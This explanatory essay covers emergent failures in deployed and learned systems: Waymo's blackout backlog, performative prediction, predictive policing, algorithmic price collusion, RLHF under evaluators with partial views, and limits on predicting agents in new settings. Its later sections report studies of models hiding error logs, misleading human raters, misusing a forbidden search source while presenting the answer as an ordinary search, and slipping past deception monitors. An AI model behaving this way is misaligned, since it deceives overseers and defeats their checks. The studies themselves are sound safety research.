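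Suppose a small outage raises the invented fleet's requests to 35 a minute. The staff can answer 40, so they keep up. In a large outage the fleet sends 60 a minute, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 30 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 600/40 = 15 minutes. The request rate in the large outage is less than double that in the small one, but the wait has gone from very short to 15 minutes and is still growing. Waymo writes that its protocol had been effective in smaller outages. That was weak evidence about a larger one, because waiting times change abruptly once requests exceed capacity.

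Stalled cars can make the queue grow faster by blocking junctions, so that other cars need help to get past. Suppose every 50 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute. If N cars are waiting, the queue grows each minute by

20 + 0.02N

After 30 minutes, about 820 cars are waiting instead of 600, and a new request will wait about 21 minutes.

The feedback has a larger effect once conditions improve. Suppose power returns to some junctions and the fleet now sends 30 requests a minute, plus those that stalled cars cause. Without feedback, a queue of 600 shrinks by 10 a minute and disappears within an hour. With feedback, the queue shrinks only if 30 + 0.02N is less than 40, which means that N must be below 500. The queue passes 500 about 20 minutes into the outage. If power returns earlier than that, the backlog clears without help. If it returns later, the queue continues to grow although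 its original cause has mostly gone, and someone has to take cars off the road. (The growth also stops when the fleet runs out of moving cars, which in San Francisco would have happened much sooner.)

The strength of this feedback on 20 December is not publicly known. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis in images of the jams were blocking others. He speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could create "spiraling delays", and that gridlock is hard to clear if the software treats each car as independent. Clearing it may require moving one particular car first.

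Lost connections may also explain some of the stops, but they are unlikely to be the main cause if Waymo's own figures are right. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost communication when the mobile network failed, and several experts suspected the same soon after the outage. But only cars that are still connected can send Waymo a surge of requests, and nearly all of the stopped cars later continued.

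The outage also overloaded Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which the city needed for dealing with stalled cars. City staff called it 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA records that Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests. A Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and other cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. A planner who counted the hotline as an independent backup would have overestimated its value, as with two detectors that share a blind spot.

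Before Waymo's repairs, each car had to assess its own junction separately, even when dozens of others were reporting the same problem at the same time. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more shared context and reduces the number of requests. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

### Predictions that change what they predict

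The outage started outside the fleet, but a system can also change its own environment and then learn from the result. Kolt and colleagues mention algorithms that predict house prices. The algorithms' predictions can influence actual prices, which then influence the next predictions.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of feedback loops in which deploying a model changes the data it is later retrained on. D(θ) denotes the distribution of data that results when developers deploy a model with parameters θ. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that this distribution does not depend on θ. If it does, each retrained model can change the distribution again once it is deployed. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its deployment returns the same model.

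Repeated retraining is certain to reach a stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the environment, the most the data distribution can shift per unit change in the parameters. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If ε is too large, retraining may never converge.

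Suppose a navigation app forecasts the travel time through a tunnel as a single number θ, and the developers retrain by setting θ to the latest average travel time. A long forecast makes some drivers avoid the tunnel, so the actual time falls. With the squared error, halved for convenience, γ and β are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1. If the travel time averages 30 − 0.5θ minutes, ε is 0.5 and the stable forecast is 20. Retraining from a forecast of 10 gives 25, 17.5, 21.25 and 19.4, and continues towards 20.

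Now suppose drivers react more strongly, so that the time averages 44 − 1.2θ minutes. The stable forecast is still 20, but ε is 1.2. A first forecast of 19 leads to 21.2, then 18.6, then 21.7, and after ten rounds the forecast is about 6 minutes from 20. Developers who respond to the growing errors by retraining more often will only speed up the swings. Moving the forecast only halfway to the latest average each time would reduce its distance from 20 by 90% in every round, but the developers would have to recognise that their own forecast was causing the errors to know this.

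Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory on real credit data by simulating a lender and applicants who adjusted their details to get better scores. Retraining converged quickly when applicants could adjust only a little, but did not converge when they could adjust a lot.

A stable model can still be misleading. Manheim describes a loop in which software predicts more crime in some areas, the police patrol those areas more, and the crimes they find there appear to confirm the prediction. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) analysed a simple model of this loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, the police send a patrol each day to one of two districts, chosen with probability proportional to the number of crimes recorded there so far, and record only the crimes the patrol discovers.

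If patrols are allocated in proportion to recorded crimes, and they discover a crime on 60% of visits to district A and 50% of visits to district B, the share of patrols that go to A eventually approaches 100%. The records exaggerate the difference between the districts long before that. If each district starts with one recorded crime and discoveries match these rates, B will have only about 320 recorded crimes when A has 1,000. With equal patrolling, B would have about 830. If both districts had the same discovery rate, the patrols would settle at a random split that depended on chance early discoveries.

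The software in this model creates its own unobserved region, because crime in a district without patrols never enters the data. Ensign and colleagues found that adding residents' reports from such districts weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. They could stop the loop by giving less weight to crimes discovered in districts that patrols visit often. The result comes from a model rather than from measurements of a police force, but it shows that a small real difference in crime between districts is enough to produce a large recorded one.

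### Sellers that learn from each other

Other learners make the environment harder to predict, because they change their behaviour in response. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two sellers that each used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that estimates action values. In every period, both sellers chose one of 15 prices at the same time and then received their profits. Each remembered only the last pair of prices, so it had 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 estimated values, one for each price in each situation. The sellers often tried prices at random at first, then gradually did so less.

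Nobody told the pricing algorithms to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. In the basic version, each unit cost the seller 1. Two sellers who each responded as well as possible to the other's current price would charge about 1.47 and earn about 0.22 each per period. Two sellers who set prices jointly, like a monopolist, would charge about 1.92 and earn about 0.34 each. The algorithms earned about 0.32 each on average, which is about 85% of the way from the lower profit to the higher one.

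Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period. The other seller cut its price in response, making the undercutting unprofitable, and both prices climbed back over the next few periods. This pattern resembles the punishments that hold a human cartel together, although the program did not specify any punishment.

Each seller could observe the other's last price but not the table of values behind it. Each therefore faces an environment with a hidden state that changes as the other seller learns. Q-learning's usual guarantees depend on the environment's rules staying fixed, so they don't apply here. No known formula gives the price the two will reach, so researchers have to run the simulation to find it. This makes the case closer to Bedau's weak emergence than the queue is.

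One criticism is that learning was very slow. The basic experiment took about 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if sellers changed their prices every five minutes. Costs and demand would certainly have changed in that time. But newer systems may be much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models made the pricing decisions and reached high prices within a few hundred periods. Small differences in the wording of the instructions considerably affected those prices, even though no version told the models to collude.

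Critics also dispute why the prices are high. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, varied what the algorithms learned from each period. Algorithms that learned only about the price they had just charged ended up with high prices, while those that also calculated what other prices would have earned ended up much closer to competitive prices. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, found that apparent collusion between simulated battery operators could result from too little exploration. On this view, prices stay high because the sellers have not discovered that lower prices would be more profitable, rather than because they have learned to threaten each other. The forced price cuts are evidence against this explanation for Calvano's sellers, but the same high prices could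 have different causes in different algorithms.

A theoretical result suggests that pricing algorithms can produce high prices without threats. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) consider a seller whose algorithm guarantees that, in hindsight, no fixed price would have done much better. A second seller chooses its prices to maximise its profit against that algorithm. Prices close to the monopoly level can follow, even if the second seller never reacts to the first. Regulators who searched each program for punishments would find none, because the high prices come from the combination of the two programs.

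Evidence from real markets is harder to get. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden shifts in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. In areas with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of the stations had adopted it. This is consistent with an effect of interaction between the algorithms, but the researchers could not inspect them, and the method may have misclassified some stations.

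### Would better simulation have found it?

Arguably, none of this needs a special word, because these are ordinary design errors that a good simulation would reveal. The outage supports this argument. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the problem should have been obvious and was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the problem an "operational management failure". Smith and his fellow legal scholar Matthew Wansley had already argued that emergency plans should allow for overwhelmed remote assistants, and a one-line calculation is enough to predict a backlog.

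Bedau's definition seems to support the argument too, since simulation can derive whatever is weakly emergent, provided it has the correct rule for the parts and the actual external conditions. If a simulation assumes that the invented cars ask for help independently, a serious backlog will practically never occur, and running it for longer does not correct the assumption. Somebody has to think of the shared condition and add it, after which a simple calculation may be enough.

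Even a simulation with the right structure can depend on a number that nobody has measured. In the invented queue, every 50 waiting cars caused one extra request a minute. If it took 100 cars instead, the queue after 30 minutes would be about 700, below the new critical size of 1,000. The backlog would then clear by itself once requests fell to 30 a minute, whereas in the original version it would not. The two versions look almost the same in normal operation, because the queue never gets long enough for the difference to matter. Engineers could estimate the number by staging a jam, similar to the mock disaster drills that Koopman told Axios Waymo should hold.

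The number of possible interactions also makes simulation difficult. A system with 50 components has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and most of these have no interaction worth studying. Engineers have to decide which interactions to simulate, and they will tend to choose those they already suspect. A seller using a pricing algorithm also doesn't have a rival's software to simulate, and can't know how the next update will change it.

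Another jam followed on 4 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks, and that some ran out of battery power and needed towing. Waymo cited unplanned road closures, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, so the fleet did not cause all of the congestion. There was no blackout, so a system for marking blackouts would not have helped.

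Designers can partly avoid having to list every cause by monitoring the quantity that the parts share. An alert for requests about dark signals detects a power outage, while an alert for total waiting time would detect a backlog from any cause. A rule that withdraws cars when the wait exceeds two minutes would limit the damage even if nobody knew why requests were increasing. Such a rule works only for shared quantities that someone has identified. On 4 July, some cars ran out of battery power, which a limit on waiting times for remote staff might not have caught.

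## Training on feedback from evaluators who see only part

A learned system can also have more information than the people who judge it. A coding assistant receives every error message the computer produces, while the person rating its work may read only a short log. If developers train the assistant on such ratings, the information the rater cannot see affects what the assistant learns.

Developers of language models commonly use this kind of training, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a prompt without necessarily answering it. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a large model that received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", produced "George W." and then wandered off into a dated news item. After RLHF and related training, a model replies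 with a sentence that names the president. RLHF usually has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and to give any output a score.
3. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs get higher scores.

### Rewarding what the evaluator believes

Earlier theory assumed that evaluators observe everything the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, dropped that assumption. In their model, each run of the system has a true return G, the total reward the evaluator would give it with full information. The evaluator receives only a sequence of observations, o, and gives each run that could have produced it a probability, much as a belief state does for single states. The evaluator's score for o, written S(o), is the average of G under that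 belief. The evaluator prefers o to another sequence o′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(S(o) − S(o′))))

where β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the higher score. With enough comparisons, developers can work out the differences between scores from how often each choice occurs. Standard RLHF treats these as differences in true return. Training therefore maximises the average score, or believed return (J_obs), instead of the average true return (J).

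Suppose an assistant installs software and half of its installations succeed. The evaluator scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If the log is visible, the evaluator learns the result every time, and the average score is 0.5. If the assistant hides the log, the evaluator assumes a 0.8 probability of success and scores every run 0.8. Training therefore favours hiding the log, even if doing so reduces the true success rate to 0.4, perhaps because the assistant can no longer use the error messages to correct its mistakes.

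The evaluator's 0.8 may have been accurate for earlier installers, so it is not necessarily careless. Lang and colleagues note that believed and true return would be equal if the evaluator knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly. Such an evaluator would score a hidden log 0.4, and training would no longer favor hiding it. But to give that score, the evaluator would already need to know the success rate.

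### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which the evaluator's score exceeds the true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which the score falls short. If E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of these errors over all runs, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy to a reference policy:

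- Deceptive inflation: E⁺ is higher, and so is believed return.
- Overjustification: E⁻ is lower, but so is true return.

When the assistant hides the log, the 60% of runs that fail are scored 0.8 too high, so the average overestimate, E⁺, is 0.48. The 40% that succeed are scored 0.2 too low, so the average underestimate, E⁻, is 0.08. Both errors are zero when the log is visible. Hiding the log raises both E⁺ and believed return, so it counts as deceptive inflation. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

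Overjustification happens because the evaluator is too suspicious. Suppose an installer always succeeds and normally prints nothing, but an evaluator who finds an empty log thinks success is only 60% likely. The installer can instead print a long report that proves success but wastes the evaluator's time, reducing the true return from 1 to 0.9. Training favours the report because the evaluator scores it 0.9 and the empty log 0.6. The evaluator's underestimate of the return, E⁻, falls from 0.4 to zero, but the evaluator is worse off.

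Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises believed return (J_obs) but not true return (J) must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any reference policy that maximises J but not J_obs. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the reference, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ is deceptive inflation because J_obs is also higher, and a lower E⁻ is overjustification because J is also lower.

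The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited, that training finds the optimum and that the evaluator's choices follow the formula above. The paper acknowledges that the last assumption is optimistic, because people also make other errors. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, and it doesn't apply if the policy that looks best is also the best.

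### When the true objective remains ambiguous

Developers could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. If they know what the evaluator believes after each observation, they can look for a return function that would explain the evaluator's choices under those beliefs. Lang and colleagues work out when this method identifies the true return function.

The evaluator's beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each observation sequence and a column for each possible run, so the evaluator's scores for a return function G are BG. If a nonzero return function G′ satisfies BG′ = 0, then G and G + G′ produce the same feedback. The feedback determines G, up to an added constant, exactly when no such G′ can arise from rewards for individual states. Kalman's rank test for observability is similar, but applies to starting states instead of return functions.

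In the installation example, suppose the developers know that a visible success is worth 1, a visible failure is worth 0, and the evaluator gives a hidden log a 0.8 chance of success. The evaluator's score of 0.8 for a hidden log then tells them only that

0.8 × (value of a hidden success) + 0.2 × (value of a hidden failure) = 0.8

If a hidden success is worth the same as a visible one, a hidden failure must be worth 0. Hiding the log then has a value of 0.4, and training favours showing it. Without that assumption, a hidden success worth 0.75 and a hidden failure worth 1 fit the feedback equally well. Hiding the log would then have a value of 0.9, so an assistant trained on those values would hide it. More ratings of the same kind could not determine which values are correct.

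Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no such ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in modelling the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But a modest error can still change the decision. If the developers estimate the evaluator's belief at 0.7 instead of 0.8, they will value a hidden failure at a third of a success and hiding at 0.6, which is again more than 0.5. In this example, any estimate below 0.76 makes hiding look like the better choice.

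The paper tests the theory on two small simulated tasks with a simulated evaluator. In one, the assistant could install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, with errors visible, install it with errors suppressed, or not install it. The trained assistant switched from suppressing errors to leaving them visible exactly where the theory predicted. In the other task, which involved the Python package NumPy, the results differed from the prediction in four of the settings tested.

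Lang and colleagues also compared standard training with a version that used the evaluator's beliefs, in four settings. Standard training never found the best action. With a trusting evaluator, the assistant skipped NumPy, because an empty log looked like a success. With a suspicious evaluator, it installed CUDA openly when skipping it would have been better, because an empty log looked like a concealed failure. The version that used the evaluator's beliefs found the best action in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the feedback was ambiguous and the assistant still suppressed errors. The feedback was also ambiguous in one of the three successful settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. These experiments check the mathematics but are not evidence about people, since the simulated evaluator followed the assumed formula and the training method was given the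 evaluator's exact beliefs.

Real evaluators probably do not assign probabilities to whole sequences of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved a simulated hand that was in front of the ball but not holding it. If developers knew that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could credit the approval to grasping rather than to being in front of the ball.

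Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believes in after some observation. Suppose the only features are "grasped" and "hovered". If every video makes the evaluator believe "grasped", the feedback contains no information about the value of hovering. A second camera angle that reveals hovering in a single video would supply that information, so evaluators do not need a clear view of every run. Developers still have to know what the evaluator believes in each case. Lang and Forré suggest estimating this from the internal features of large models, but do not test the idea.

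Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues applied a related idea to conversation in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). They introduced a measure of deception called belief misalignment, which agreed with human judgements better than the other measures tested. Training with this measure as the reward substantially reduced deception. To use such a measure, developers must know the facts and be able to estimate the listener's beliefs, which is easier in a designed dialogue than in open-ended work.

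### Do people approve more wrong answers?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran experiments with people to test whether RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more correct. They used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct.

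Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers to the questions, and 10 students with Python experience evaluated the programs. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 problems per task. They were not told which model had produced each output, and nobody judged the same problem twice. For the questions, the researchers trained one model on a task-specific reward and another on a general reward learned from public preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise.

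| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluator error, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed. Evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the outputs produced after RLHF, so this was not due to less effort. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

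Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticised this training set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions lacked the information needed to answer them. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. On those questions, the model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so the model could raise its score only by sounding better.

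Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and made a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so the higher reward now reflected better answers. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. This suggests that missing text was not the only cause of the original result. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code also truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

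The original researchers replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that such cuts are common in training software, and that withholding the passage imitates evaluators who have no time to check it. Their reply is reasonable if the study is a demonstration of what can happen when the judge cannot check the answer. But it does not make the study good evidence about ordinary RLHF, because developers would normally give the model the text it must answer questions about. Lang's theory also assumes that the system has full information, which it did not have here.

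A study of shopping advice is closer to Lang's assumptions, because the chatbot had the facts and the customer did not. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one chatbot on ratings made straight after the conversation and another on ratings made after a simulated outcome, such as learning that a television lacked the resolution the customer required. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the second chatbot cannot improve its rating by raising false hopes. Another language model supplied the training ratings, but 200 people took part in the final test.

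Just after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether the product met their requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. Customers' outcomes were scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price. The first chatbot's customers averaged −0.16, worse than buying nothing, and the second's averaged 0.43. The delayed ratings helped because the outcome revealed the relevant fact. A simulation that ended at delivery would not penalise a chatbot for concealing that a television tends to fail after two years.

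### What tools and automatic checks observe

Better tools might help evaluators avoid some of these errors, but not all. In Wen and colleagues' study, the people evaluating programs could write their own tests and run the code, yet they approved nearly half of the wrong programs produced after RLHF. Some of these programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test. In one pair of wrong programs, only the one from after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests, although it passed just 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the one from before RLHF passed 58.3%.

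A tool that examines the model's internal activity need not, in principle, rely on its outputs. Wen and colleagues tried one such detector, which had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

Automatic checks, another proposed replacement for human judgement, can also observe too little. The programming reward in this study was an automatic check that observed only the program's output on two simple inputs. A program that fails on 10% of inputs will pass two randomly chosen tests 81% of the time, but it will pass 34 such tests, the benchmark's average number, only about 3% of the time. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, which for programs meant passing all the tests, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. More thorough checks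 therefore help, although 34 tests of a program's output still would not reveal that it also deletes a file.

A check can even be completely accurate about the result and still miss how the system obtained it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, gave three small language models search questions and access to a forbidden source that contained the answers. Before training, the models used the forbidden source less than 1% of the time. After training for task success, they used it at least 99.7% of the time, and in 5% to 15% of cases they presented the answer as the result of an ordinary search. (A benchmark that counted only correct answers would have recorded this as progress.)

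A fixed monitor that penalised suspected deception left use of the forbidden source at 100%, 99.7% and 37% in the three models. Forbidden use can fall at first under such a monitor and then rise again. Li and colleagues explain that once one deceptive output escapes the monitor, training reinforces it.

They therefore trained the monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads the full record of the agent's actions and has to quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence for it. A separate verifier rewards the monitor and penalises the agent if the quotations are in the record and support the accusation. This reduced use of the forbidden source to zero in all three models. Without the source, they answered 38–47% of questions correctly, compared with 16–33% before any training. The method worked about as well when a smaller model monitored the largest agent. When the researchers removed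 the check that the quotations were real, forbidden use returned to almost 100%.

Li and colleagues also prove that honest behaviour is the only stable outcome if the verifier's errors are small enough and the penalties outweigh the gains from deception. In the installation example, hiding the log raises the believed return by 0.3. Failures occur in 60% of runs, so a penalty just above 0.5 is enough if the monitor exposes every hidden failure. If it exposes only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 5, which makes false accusations proportionally more harmful.

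In the paper's role-playing task, the largest model's deception rate fell from 69% to 31% with training for task success, although the paper states that this training drove deception to nearly 100% on all tasks. The tests used the same kinds of task as the training, so they do not show how the agents would behave in other work, or whether a model that recognises tests would behave differently outside them.

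The method also depends on a complete record. In the installation example, the record would include the command that discards error messages, but not the messages themselves. A monitor could penalise the command even if the record doesn't show whether the installation failed. If an installation fails without any suspicious command or error message, the monitor has nothing to quote.

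## Predicting behaviour in conditions not yet observed

Developers usually want to use a system in conditions where they have not trained or tested it, such as in another hospital or on a task that no evaluator has rated. They can infer some facts about its behaviour there from the records they already have, but not others, however many records they collect under the old conditions.

In a well-known example from the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, partly so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains that the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less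 often than other patients. The model did not account for this difference in care.

Suppose a hospital gives intensive care to all its patients with asthma, and 5% of them die, compared with 10% of other patients. Without intensive care, 20% of the patients with asthma would die. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma. If the hospital relies on that prediction and sends them home, 20% of them will die. The records include no patients with asthma who stayed at home, so they can't show whether the death rate there would be 20% or 2%.

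The researchers' most accurate model was a neural network, but they decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected a pattern about asthma once they knew of it, but the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

### Two internal models that fit the same data

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out exactly what an observer can infer about an AI's decisions in a new environment from its decisions in an old one. They assume that the AI acts as if it had a world model and always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. (Researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Here it means a model of how causes, including the AI's own decisions,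 produce effects.)

Their main assumption, which they call grounding, is that the AI's model matches the training environment. For every decision d, the model gives each combination of results V the probability that it really has:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)

P̂ is the AI's probability and P is the true probability. The observers also know the true probabilities, because they have records of what followed each decision, but they do not know the mechanisms in the AI's model.

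Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable in a new environment if observers can rule out at least one decision, whichever internal model the AI has. It is strongly predictable if they can rule out all decisions but one.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1. In the training data, 40% of patients have Z = 1. Treatment A works for half of these patients and B for all of them. Across all patients, A works for 40% and B for 60%, so the AI normally chooses B.

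Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. For patients who would have had Z = 1 anyway, the second drug changes nothing. For the other 60%, nobody has observed what either treatment does when Z is 1, and the AI's internal model could contain almost anything. The table shows two possibilities, with each number as a share of all patients.

| Patients for whom the treatment works | Treatment A | Treatment B |
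|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 without the drug, both models | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Z changed by the drug, first model | 0 | 0.4 |
| Z changed by the drug, second model | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models reproduce every frequency in the training data. An AI with the first model will choose B for patients on the second drug, and an AI with the second model will choose A. More records of patients who do not take the drug would not help distinguish the models, since both make the same predictions for those patients.

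### What observers can still rule out

The observers can calculate the lowest value that the AI could expect from a decision d and the highest value that it could expect from another decision d*:

lowest(d) = E_d[Y | z] × P_d(z)

highest(d*) = E_d*[Y | z] × P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

Y is the outcome, between 0 and 1, and z is the value that the drug fixes. P_d(z) is the share of training patients who have that value under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is their average outcome. The first line assumes that d fails for everyone whose blood pressure the drug changes, and the second assumes that d* works for all of them.

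The paper's first theorem is that the AI is weakly predictable exactly when lowest(d) is greater than highest(d*) for some pair of decisions. The AI will then not choose d*. If no pair meets the condition, each decision is at least as good as the others in some internal model that fits the data. (When the AI also uses a context c, such as the patient's age, the theorem replaces z with c and z together in the first term of each line. It then divides each line by P(c, z) + 1 − P(z) for the decision in question.)

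For the medical AI, the value of A lies between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and the value of B lies between 0.4 and 1. These ranges overlap, so the observers cannot rule out either treatment. They do know that the AI cannot prefer A by more than 0.4 or B by more than 0.8. This would help if the treatments differed in some other known way. For example, if A had a side effect that the AI counted as a loss of 0.5, the observers could predict that it would choose B.

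The result also depends on how common the new condition was during training. With the same success rates, the observers could rule out A if more than two thirds of the training patients had Z = 1. If 70% did, B would work for at least 70% of all patients and A for at most 35% + 30% = 65%.

Data from several environments can narrow the range further. For instance, if the second drug changed both blood pressure and heart rate, records of patients on a drug that changes only heart rate could help. But if observers know only that something affecting blood pressure has changed, and not how, they can rule out nothing. Bellot and colleagues also consider an older population in which 90% of patients have Z = 1, for unknown reasons. Given this information, the AI could prefer A by up to about 0.55, and there is no useful limit on how much it could prefer B.

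These limits assume that the AI knows the training environment perfectly and pursues the goal that observers think it pursues. If its probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1, the limits widen from 0.4 and 0.8 to about 0.55 and 0.88. If it pursues a hidden goal with no known relation to the official one, no limit remains.

Even perfect knowledge of the training environment would not reveal all of the AI's beliefs about it. Suppose the average outcome for a group of patients is 0.7, and observers want to know what average the AI believes the same people would have had if they had belonged to another group. Any average from 0 to 1 is consistent with the AI's behaviour. Observers therefore cannot infer from behaviour alone whether the AI regards its decisions as fair by this comparison.

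The main objection to such bounds is that they allow for every internal model that fits the data, however strange. A doctor may have good reason to think that lowering a patient's blood pressure does not reverse the effect of a treatment. Bellot and colleagues show that including this kind of knowledge tightens the bounds, but it has to come from a source other than the AI's past behaviour.

A simpler option is for developers to give the AI invented records of patients on the second drug and see what it recommends. This is probably the best method for one foreseeable drug, because it lets developers observe the AI's behaviour instead of predicting it. It works only for drugs that somebody has thought to test, and only if the AI responds to invented records as it would to real ones.

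### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the pneumonia example, every accurate model of the hospital's records would contain the misleading pattern, because it helps to predict deaths there. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish this problem from underspecification, in which a training process can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). Some of these models may do well in new conditions and others badly, and the process provides no basis for choosing between them.

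One of their examples is an epidemic. In its early stages, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. A transmission rate of 0.2 with 10 infectious days and a rate of 0.6 with 2 infectious days both give a growth rate of 0.1. In the standard model of epidemics, the first disease peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once and the second with about 1.5%. A forecaster with only the early counts could not tell which to expect, even if the model were perfect.

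D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which determines arbitrary details of training such as the starting parameters. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was not clearly correlated with its accuracy on altered ones, and its accuracy on one kind of alteration did not clearly predict its accuracy on another. Choosing the copy that is most accurate on pixelated photographs would therefore not ensure good accuracy on, say, low-contrast ones.

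The 56-point drop shared by all copies is much larger than the differences between them. Underspecification explains only the differences. A developer could have discovered the drop by testing any one copy on pixelated images, but would have had to test every copy to find the best one.

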